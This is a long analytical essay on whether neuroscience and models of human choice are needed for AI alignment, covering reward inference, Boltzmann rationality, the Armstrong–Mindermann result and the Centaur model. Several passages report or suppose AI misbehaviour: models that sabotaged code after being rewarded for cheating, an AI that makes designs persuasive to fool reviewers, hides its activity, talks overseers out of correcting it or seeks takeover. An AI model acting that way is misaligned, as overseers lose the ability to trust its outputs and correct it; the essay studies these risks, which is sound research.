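Another commenter on *Neuroscience and Alignment* compared the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole, because social pressures and biological limits, such as skull size, shape it throughout a person's life. The commenter suggested that the same decision procedures in a brain 357 times larger might no longer produce anything we would recognise as good. The author answered that few people would lose the drive not to kill their friends and family, however large their brains became, and that working out which conditions keep values stable is a technical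 problem, not a philosophical one.

If values depend on conditions, as the reply implies, a faithful record of how someone's brain works today isn't enough to build a safe and much more powerful mind. Researchers would also need to know how the values change when the conditions do. A mechanistic model is supposed to predict such changes, so anyone who takes this route has good reason to want one. But nobody could test its predictions on a person who thinks thousands of times faster or can make copies of themselves.

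### Is there a short description to find?

*What Even Is This Timeline*, a 2026 essay, makes the broadest case for understanding the mind. It argues that a serious alignment plan would rest on detailed knowledge of the mechanisms behind intelligence and human values. Under such a plan, engineers would know what each part of the brain contributes and could write code that did the same work in a purer form.

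The essay then calls this plan completely intractable. It adds that building human-level AI looked just as intractable fifteen years ago, so there seemed to be plenty of time. Engineers then became very good at fitting large networks to data, without the theoretical breakthroughs that people had expected to come first. The essay is thus better evidence about what would justify confidence in an AI than about what would make one safe. An AI could be safe even if nobody had shown that it was, though few people would want to be the first to rely on it.

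A commenter on *Terrified Comments* rejected even the ideal, as a failure to learn from deep learning. On this view, intelligence is mostly a huge collection of particular habits and facts, because the world is complicated. Office software similarly needs a vast amount of code because it has to allow for nearly everything people might want to do with a document. There may be a short description of how a network learns, but not of what it has learned. Someone who understood every region of the brain would know what each region is trained to do and how it connects to the others, but still couldn't write down its contents.

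Another participant pointed out that researchers sometimes find simple structure inside messy networks. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle. Each such finding explains one phenomenon, and most of the network remains obscure. The same may be true of values. There could be a compact account of how people learn to care about fairness, but not of everything they count as fair. Deep learning makes a compact account of what people count as fair look unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a compact account of how they learn to care about it, because networks themselves are trained by short rules. Believing that values are irreducibly complicated is also no reason to feel safer, since, as a reply to the commenter noted, it would mean that nobody could reach the level of understanding needed to trust a machine smarter than people.

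AI companies now work around the lack of such a description. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in ordinary language the character and values the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have, and it plays a large part in training. The method relies on what the model has already learned about people from text. One commenter on *What Even Is This Timeline* guessed that human values would take up a few gigabytes if anyone wrote them out. A document of 30-odd pages is too short to contain them, but it can refer to them if the model has already learned them.

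The risk is that an AI model will draw the wrong conclusion from its training. *What Even Is This Timeline* describes models that endorsed Nazi politics after developers trained them on harmless biographical facts about Hitler. In another case, developers told models not to cheat on programming tasks but rewarded them when they did, and the models later sabotaged code. They didn't do so if the developers told them that cheating was acceptable in training. Nobody needed a model of the human brain to find or fix these problems. Still, the results show that people can guess wrong about what a model will conclude from its training, and the essay leaves open whether this kind of alignment will matter in the long run.

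Even a perfect description of human values might not be enough. *The Pointers Problem* argues that an AI given one still wouldn't know how to act on it, because the values would be written in concepts that the AI may not use. If a woman wants her grandmother to be well, for example, an AI that represents the world differently has to work out what in its own model corresponds to the grandmother and to being well. Neuroscience could supply at most the human side of this translation. The AI might also score well by manipulating people instead of serving them.

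### An AI that thinks unlike us

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that a good AI would share something of the human mind. *Beneficial Misalignment* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Poggio Lab at MIT, questions whether it should. Cheung uses "alignment" to mean resemblance to brains. Cheung's example is Move 37, played by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The chance that a human would have played this move was about 1 in 10,000, and the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Cheung concludes that developers should match AI to the outcomes people want and leave it free to reach them in its own way.

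The AlphaGo example supports Cheung's argument for tasks whose goals are easy to state. The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo's designers didn't need a theory of what humans value. No such rule defines "a good transport system" or "a fair settlement", and specifying the outcome is the part of alignment that people find hard. Cheung's argument is therefore a strong one against the need for human-like thinking, but it does very little to show that we don't need to know what humans want.

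In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, argues that an AI may need less of that knowledge. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of AI. The first is one that people would trust to shape the whole future without ever correcting it. Its values would have to be almost exactly right, because a small error in them could ruin everything if the AI pursued its values hard enough. The second follows instructions and doesn't resist correction or seize power. Carlsmith thinks its motives could be rather strange, so long as they reliably lead it to reject dangerous actions.

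An AI that wants as few lies as possible in the world might tell one now to prevent five later, whereas an AI that refuses to lie considers only whether this action is a lie. Carlsmith wants instruction-following to work in the second way, so that an AI obeys an order to shut down even though it can't obey any orders afterwards. Whether it complies also depends on how much it wants power, how averse it is to the means of getting it, and how much it fears failing. Developers can work on all of these, and can also limit its opportunities to gain power.

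This is the best argument against the claim that models of human values are necessary, but Carlsmith acknowledges that it has drawbacks. Strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. An AI that wants some long-term result may also find a harmful route that its prohibitions don't cover, such as a way to take over without lying if it won't lie.

Image classifiers can fail on altered pictures that look unchanged to people, and two writers differ on how tolerable this is. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain* shows a photograph of a chihuahua that a model labels a microwave after someone adds a little carefully chosen noise. More data and computing power haven't solved the problem, and the article argues that learning how brains avoid it would make AI safer. Carlsmith replies, in effect, that classifiers with this weakness are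 reliable enough for many real uses. Both can be right, because the weakness matters most when someone is searching for inputs that cause failure. Attackers do this, and so might a powerful AI that searches for plans its overseers will approve.

The article, whose author also worked on a longer plan for using neuroscience in AI safety, makes only the moderate claim. It argues that developers could borrow useful computations from the brain rather than copy all of it, since people are not safe in every respect. It also concedes that scientists poorly understand many of the relevant computations, including how people balance competing rewards and how they simulate one another's minds. Even if the models would help, they may therefore not be ready in time.

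An AI that accepts correction should need less information about people than one that has to know everything they value. *Terrified Comments* notes that "let yourself be steered by your creator" is a much simpler idea than the full list of things humans want, and that an alien building its own AI would need it too. But no one has a formal solution. An AI that is unsure what its creators want could ask them questions, but a powerful enough one might take their brains apart to learn how they would answer every possible question. Ruling this out requires some account of which ways of learning from people are legitimate, and so does ruling out an AI that talks its overseers into never correcting it. That account has to refer to human psychology somewhere, but a rough account might be enough.

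### When a model of people becomes a danger

An AI that understands people well enough to serve them can also use that understanding against them. Kumar and Garrabrant give this as one reason to develop safe AI that doesn't model humans at all in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything an AI learns about what people approve of or how they think, so their warning applies to predictive models as well as mechanistic ones.

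Their main example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. The developers test it on invented cities, and its designs look good. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what impresses reviewers, the design may only look good, so the reviewers' approval is weaker evidence.

Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 80% of an AI's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.76 ÷ 0.80, or 95%. Suppose that another AI has the same share of good designs but makes its bad ones so persuasive that reviewers approve 90% of them. The probability falls to 0.76 ÷ 0.94, or about 81%, which is barely higher than the 80% the developers could have assumed without any review.

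Avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system will gradually select for versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, since it acts only when the developers make a change, not every time the AI searches for a design.

They also worry that a bug in an AI's goal would be more dangerous if the goal refers to human preferences. In the worst case, a misplaced minus sign would make the AI pursue what people most want to avoid. Good knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty AI hide its activity or exploit its overseers' blind spots. And a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

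Mechanistic models worsen the problem of manipulation because, unlike merely predictive models, they predict the effects of changing a part. The hypothetical raters described earlier check the facts only if two answers sound equally confident. A predictive model might forecast which answer they will choose. With a mechanistic model, a manipulator could also work out how to change their choice by making the false answer sound more certain, so that they don't check it.

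Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that their alternative is difficult. A system that knows nothing about people might prove theorems or build machines atom by atom, but it is unclear how to use those abilities to bring about a good future. Someone has to state the task, and people leave things out when they do. Even puzzles contain information about the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in artificially generated worlds instead of on human text and video. Companies have since trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, from which the models learn about people, so avoiding human models entirely is no longer an option for those systems.

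Developers can still choose who gets a better model of human raters. If auditors use a model of raters' mistakes to redesign the review, for instance by hiding how confident an answer sounds, they make manipulation harder. If the developer uses the same model to train the AI, the AI may learn which mistakes its reviewers are likely to make. The auditors lose their advantage if they publish their model and the next AI trains on the publication. Still, the difference between these uses is a reason to judge a proposed model by how its users would control access to it and apply it, as well as by its accuracy.

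### Getting the useful parts first

Cvitkovic's 2022 essay *Cause Area* applies similar reasoning to neurotechnology, meaning any tool that directly observes or alters the nervous system, from antidepressants to electrodes. Some of these tools could help with alignment. Brain scans might detect people's moral judgments without relying on what they say, or separate a judgment from the excuses that follow it. Reliable lie detection might let companies that control powerful chips sell them only to customers who can show they don't plan to build dangerous AI.

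The dangers are also large. A device that raises its user's earning power might slowly reduce their empathy. One that increased empathy across a society might make people dangerously tolerant of antisocial behaviour. An authoritarian government could use such tools to monitor or change its citizens' values. Cvitkovic therefore wants funders to identify the tools that most reduce risk and develop those first. At the time, neuroscience received about $20 billion a year, of which about $4 billion went to non-drug tools for the brain and spinal cord. Almost nobody was trying to develop the tools in this order.

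*How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026) discusses the possibility that better brain data will produce better models of the brain, which AI researchers could then use. If those models reveal how brains learn so efficiently, they could help researchers build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

Cvitkovic estimated that, with a concerted effort, tools then in development could meaningfully help AI safety in 10 to 20 years (2032 to 2042). On the existing path, the average estimate for large effects of any kind was 30 years. Even then, researchers would have better measurements but would still need an explanation. A commenter on *Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment* recalls predicting, around 2010, that a research community would draft a set of values for human-level AI based on neuroscience before anyone came close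 to building it. The commenter now describes this as a path not taken, and argues that following it would require theories of the mind as well as experiments and data.

These dates count against waiting for a complete model of human values, but much less against smaller models. The model of raters who check tone before facts needs no new scanner and could improve the training of AI systems that companies are building now, but it covers only one kind of mistake. The same choices can come from different preferences combined with different errors. Whether models like this one can correct the evidence that AI learns from depends on this difficulty, which better data alone can't remove.

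## Can values be inferred from behaviour without knowing how people err?

Reward inference means working out what someone wants from what they do, say or choose, and writing the answer down as a reward function. Since people make mistakes, nobody can do it without a choice model. Most researchers use Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with odds that rise exponentially with the difference in reward. For two options, it gives

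P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options, and b is the inverse temperature, which sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At b = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high b the person almost never errs.

Developers who train AI assistants on human judgments usually rely on this formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model when b is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that training a scoring network on pairs of answers amounts to fitting the formula, with the network's scores as the rewards and the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices as the loss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls this the standard approach for language models. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula but trains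 the assistant on the comparisons without a separate scoring network.

Alignment researchers rarely discuss what the formula leaves out. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% did not define values.

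### One percentage, several explanations

Suppose a rater picks A over B 73% of the time. The formula then fixes b(R_A − R_B) at about 1, but it doesn't fix b or R_A − R_B separately.

| b | R_A − R_B | Chance of picking A | What it says about the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | Prefers A, and is fairly unreliable |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | Prefers A by less, and is more reliable |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | Prefers B, and systematically chooses badly |

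The difference between the top two rows is mostly harmless, because rewards have no natural unit. If the same rater picks B over C 88% of the time, that product is about 2, so the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B for any positive b. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect the predicted choices either. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model determines rewards only up to such a constant, and only among items linked by comparisons.

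The bottom row reverses what the rater wants, and more choices of the same kind would never rule it out. Nobody believes it describes an ordinary rater, and developers exclude it when they fix b at 1. But they assume that value rather than learn it from the data.

The formula also assumes that b is the same for every question. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses the case where people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a rater. A is long and technical, so the rater skims it, and b falls from 1 to 0.5 in any comparison that includes A. The rater then picks A over C 82% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. A scoring network trained on those two comparisons will rank B above A, although the rater thinks A is better.

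If the developer also asks the rater to compare A and B directly, the rater picks A 62% of the time, and no set of scores fits all three percentages. The paper proves that fitting scores exist only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Here the log odds are 0.5 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −1.5 for C over A, which add up to 1. When the sum isn't zero, the scores depend on which comparisons the developer asked for.

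Differences between people cause a similar problem. If 100 raters each judge a pair once and 73 pick A, all 100 may prefer A and be equally prone to error, or 73 may firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. A developer who treats the 27 as mistaken may therefore be overriding a real preference without noticing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal which types of rater are in the group, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

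### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that the problem of the negative b is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce the person's behaviour. They also assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

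Take a commuter who carries an umbrella on rainy mornings, except when running late. At least five descriptions are compatible with this behaviour.

| What the commuter wants (reward) | How the commuter chooses (planner) |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Sensibly, but forgets things when in a hurry |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore any reward |
| To do exactly what the commuter does, forgetting included | Perfectly |
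| To avoid doing exactly those things | As badly as possible, every time |
| To get wet | Badly, except by luck when in a hurry |

All five predict the same actions every morning, so they get the same negative log-likelihood on any held-out data. But an AI assistant that believed the top row would remind the commuter about the umbrella on late, rainy mornings, while one that believed the bottom row would hide the umbrella.

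Armstrong and Mindermann's proof starts from the fact that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. An AI that knows only the behaviour therefore can't protect itself against being badly wrong. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

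When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose the simplest planner and reward compatible with the behaviour take a million bits to write down. A programmer can add a few hundred bits that run this program to get the behaviour, and then define a new reward that is 1 for doing whatever the behaviour prescribes and 0 for anything else. A planner that takes the action with the highest reward completes the description in the table's third row. This description is at most a few hundred bits longer than the simplest one, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude it. Similar additions produce the second and fourth rows.

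The bottom row needs even less work. The programmer puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner, and the two cancel. A sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are therefore almost equally simple.

These results hold for any programming language in which such additions are short, which includes the ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible description has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would need the size of the effect for both, and a reason to call it an error. People's judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and sometimes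 change in response to argument.

The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to infer a person's values. It doesn't show that behaviour carries no information about them. People regularly infer what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions, and call these normative assumptions. Some concern the planner. For example, assuming that people get simple, familiar choices right more often than not rules out the table's bottom row. Others concern the reward. If we assume that the commuter wants to stay dry, we learn that hurrying causes forgetting, and we can then guess that a phone left at home when the commuter was running late was also forgotten.

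### What a roughly right choice model costs

Even with such assumptions, nobody has an exact model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a complete account of how preferences become behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is whether values inferred with a slightly wrong model are still close to correct.

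Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small error in the assumed model of how people choose can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. They consider tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any set of observed actions and any assumed choice model, they can construct an imaginary person who is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person differs from the model almost only at the exact actions in the data, and they say such a person is unlikely to exist.

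Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward of something makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average error of the choice model, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error therefore halves this upper limit, but a given improvement to the model may still not improve the inferred reward. Nobody knows c for real people, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition.

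Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the hopeful result in small settings. In one, ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the pad. The researchers then trained a network to imitate the players and mixed its behaviour into the learner's choice model. The more they mixed in, the more accurately the learner located the pad. But the learner had to infer only one number, and the realistic choice model was based on the same people whose goal the learner was inferring.

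Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They count an error in the choice model as harmless if the inferred reward still ranks all possible ways of behaving as the true reward does. They prove that this holds only if the real person acts exactly as the model would with a reward that gives the same ranking. A wrong b is harmless as long as it is positive, because b = 2 with a gap of 0.5 predicts the same choices as b = 1 with a gap of 1. If the model assumes that people always choose optimally, no error is harmless.

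Even the Boltzmann model fails the test if it is wrong about how much people discount the future. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, proves that for a wide class of choice models, no error in the discount rate is small enough to be safe. Suppose a reward function gives a bonus of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone who values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one, the penalty is worth 900 on entry, so the two cancel. A learner that assumes 90% can't tell from behaviour whether the reward function includes such a bonus and penalty. But if the true figure is 89%, the penalty is worth only 890 on entry, and the remaining 10 can outweigh ordinary rewards of 1. The remainder grows with the bonus and penalty, so it can outweigh ordinary rewards of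 any size. The paper proves a matching result for errors about what the person's actions lead to.

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who derive a limit for this kind of error, but the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with strange rewards for entering rooms. Hong and colleagues' limit is also loose. With five actions and discount rates near 90%, it equals the error in the rate multiplied by about 1,000 times the largest reward and by 2/c. Both results suggest that researchers should restrict which rewards count as plausible as well as improve the choice model. Discounting needs particular care because the usual models assume a constant rate, and Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate.

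### Errors that reveal what people want

Mistakes can also reveal how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. Someone who always picks the better answer reveals the order of two answers but not how far apart they are, while someone who errs more often when the answers are close reveals both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a version of this for people who are still learning a task. An observer who knows only that the learner's mistakes will become negligible over time can identify the learner's preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing else. An observer who can assume something like Boltzmann rationality can estimate the whole reward function with bounded error. But the paper points out that a perfectly Boltzmann learner would have to know the value of every action exactly. Such a learner errs only in choosing, whereas real people often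 misjudge the values too.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that biases sometimes made their rewards easier to infer, provided that the learner knew which bias the person had. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality did much worse, and this loss was much larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a person on a grid can walk to a nearby reward or a more distant one, but looks only four steps ahead and never notices the distant one. The person's choice of the nearby reward therefore gives no information about the distant one, but a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers from it that the nearby reward can't be much worse.

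In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how the person plans, then used it to infer rewards. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But to learn the planner, they had to replace exact planning with an approximation that a network could be trained on, and this worsened the results by far more than learning the bias had improved them. They recommended combining data with knowledge of particular human biases.

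Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate priorities and errors together, though from the choices of language models rather than people. Their choice model allows for five departures from perfect choice: caring less about later consequences, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating the previous action, and lapsing altogether. They instructed each language model to play a character with set priorities, such as one who cares about the environment more than money, and had it play three games about shared resources. Their model predicted held-out choices better than one that assumed optimal planning.

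The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with some divergences. This check is valuable because there is no written record of a person's true priorities to compare against, though a language model may also fail to follow its instructions. Abels and colleagues also measured the models' priorities with standard tests from behavioural economics, but the results did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. None of the five departures is a tendency to pick the worst option, so their method rules out the sign-flipped explanation by assumption, as does every other method that works.

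### Do language models already know?

A common reply is that developers no longer need to infer values from choices, because language models have learned from text what people say they value. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on this knowledge. The reply has some merit, because writers often distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. A model trained on many sentences like "she forgot her umbrella and got soaked" is unlikely to infer that people who leave their umbrellas at home want to get wet.

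Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to a language model, though, because writing is also behaviour. Even someone who could predict every sentence people write would need to assume that the sentences are mostly sincere, and that the writers mostly understand themselves and others, to infer values from them. The training text supplies the normative assumptions that the theorem shows are needed. This solves the problem for many everyday purposes, but any errors in the writers' assumptions carry over to the model.

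At least one of those assumptions is measurably wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to reason step by step and predict people's recorded choices in about 9,800 gambling problems, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the option that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what people do.

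Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier psychology experiment, people had ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets, all made by someone else, by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Both rankings fitted a model in which the person choosing is close to rational. People overestimate one another's rationality, and the language models have apparently learned to do the same. The researchers suggest that training on edited text may contribute, since editors remove mistakes.

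Suppose someone turns down a guaranteed $1 for a 1% chance of $50, a gamble worth 50 cents on average. An observer who assumes the choice is rational has to conclude that the person values $50 more than 100 times as much as $1, or enjoys gambling. But the person may be giving too much weight to small chances, which is how prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, explains such gambles. An AI that mistakes this error for a preference might offer the person more lottery tickets.

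The experiments date from 2024, and results from newer models are mixed. Bini and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a large set of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more as people do, but often answered those about beliefs rationally. Rational answers are desirable in an adviser, but they are not evidence that such models predict these biases in their users.

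A model can make human-like choices without weighing things as people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 language models to choose between standard and premium versions of products. When the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than a routine replacement, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version. A recent theory attributes the same shift in people to a change in attention that gives quality more weight and price less. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. The researchers compared the models with a theory, not with new human data, so the mismatch could partly reflect errors in the theory. Still, if a developer asks a language model why a customer chose a premium product, a plausible answer doesn't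 prove that the model has the reason right.

### Procedures or neurons?

If behaviour alone can't separate wants from errors, looking inside the person might. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds very good cards, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair, but he has been playing as if he has it. She calls his bet. She may want to win and think, from the cards, that he probably doesn't have the pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he does. Each explanation involves a different algorithm in her head, so someone who could read the algorithm might know what she wants.

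A procedural model can partly separate Alice's values from her errors without any brain data. An experimenter could hide Bob's behaviour from Alice in some hands and see whether her calls change. If they don't, she is judging by the cards, and her calls are hard to explain as an attempt to lose. If they do, her goal remains unclear, because she may want to win and have mistaken Bob's confidence for a bluff.

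Brain recordings might help here, for instance by showing how Alice reacts when Bob turns over the winning cards. But a researcher would have to know that the activity indicates pleasure rather than surprise. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about the algorithm, which is informative only if a quantity labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. Researchers learn what such signals mean from cases where they assume they know what the person wants, such as when a thirsty person is given water. Interpreting neural data therefore requires normative assumptions too. The data are still useful because these assumptions come from simple cases, where people hardly disagree, rather than from the case in dispute.

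Developers who train assistants on raters' choices can start by modelling the procedures raters use to choose. Suppose experiments confirm the hypothetical model in which raters compare tone before they check facts. The developer can then estimate a separate b for pairs that differ in tone, or equalise the tone before asking. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, building simple decision rules into preference learning. The developer still has to assume that a judgment made after checking the facts is closer to what the rater values than one made on tone. But raters can read that assumption and say whether they accept it, which they could not do if it were hidden in a scoring network.

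## How well do AI models trained on human behaviour predict people?

To model the procedures raters use, a developer needs a separate theory for each kind of judgment and experiments to test it. Another approach is to train one large network on records of what people did in many different experiments, without specifying any procedure. The best-known network of this kind is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as able to predict and simulate people's behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

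### Turning experiments into text

Centaur's training data, Psych-101, come from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. Some participants chose between gambles, or between slot machines with unknown odds. Others memorised items, learned categories from feedback or planned several steps ahead. Binz and colleagues selected experiments that had public records of every trial and could be written out as text without losing much information.

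They converted the experiments into transcripts by hand. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The transcript gives the rules and then, for each tree, records how leafy and branchy it is, which key the participant pressed to accept or reject it, and how many points they won.

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Retraining all of them would have been expensive, so they froze Llama and attached low-rank adapters. A layer of the network multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W. The adapter adds a correction made from two thin tables, L₁ and L₂, so the layer's output becomes

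XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets the strength of the correction. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million numbers. Centaur's adapters have a rank of 8, which means that L₁ would have 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ 8 rows and 8,000 columns. Together they contain 128,000 numbers, or 0.2% as many as W. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters.

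During training, the model predicted the text of each transcript in order, but only its predictions of the participant's responses were scored. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and longer training led to overfitting. This procedure doesn't specify how people remember, compare or decide. Llama had already learned a great deal about people from text, and the adapters shifted its predictions towards what the participants did.

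### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of the training data. They compared it with Llama and with 14 existing models from cognitive science and statistics, each suited to particular tasks. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better.

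| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur predicted the behaviour of new people better than the cognitive models did in every experiment but one. Its average score was 0.44, against 0.56 for the cognitive models, where lower is better. A model would score 0.44 if it always gave the person's actual response a probability of 64%, and 0.56 if that probability were 57%. This is a clear improvement, but it still leaves a lot of human behaviour unpredicted.

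The comparison also favours Centaur somewhat. Each cognitive model used the same fitted parameters for everyone, whereas researchers usually fit such models to each person, as Namazova and colleagues point out. Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the transcript. Binz and colleagues also had it predict each response without access to the others in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between sooner and later payments, and it did only about as well as the cognitive models. Part of its advantage therefore comes from having more information about the person.

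The new story in the second row of the table is for a game called the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly during the game. If a rocket flies to its less likely planet and the player finds treasure, someone who just repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same rocket again. Someone who plans ahead will take the other rocket, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. People use both strategies, in different proportions.

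Psych-101 contained the rocket version of the game, and the test used a version with magic carpets. The structure was the same, so only the wording was new to Centaur. The game with three options was a bigger change. Binz and colleagues had fitted the cognitive model to a two-option game, and it scored little better on this one than random guessing, which would score 1.10. But Centaur's training data in Psych-101 also included games with more than three options. Logical reasoning is the best test of the four, because Psych-101 contained no experiments on it. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though in one of the six the difference could have been due to chance.

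Binz and colleagues also had Centaur take part in an experiment in which people had guessed what another player would do in four economic games. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur guessed correctly 64% of the time for people and 35% of the time for artificial agents, and the original participants had shown the same pattern. Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that Centaur has learned something specifically human.

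They then checked whether training on behaviour had also made Centaur's internal activity more like brain activity. Using brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, they fitted a formula that predicts activity in each brain region from activity inside the model. Centaur did better than Llama. Its best predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and the participants had pressed the keys with their right hands. The improvement may therefore largely reflect Centaur's accuracy in predicting key presses. In a second dataset, from five people who read 1,000 sentences, the extra training raised the correlation by 0.007 on average, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero.

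### Where the behaviour stops looking human

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that these tests were too easy. A good average score doesn't show that a model reproduces the particular effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. When they made simple changes to experiments or gave absurd instructions, the model behaved in ways no person would.

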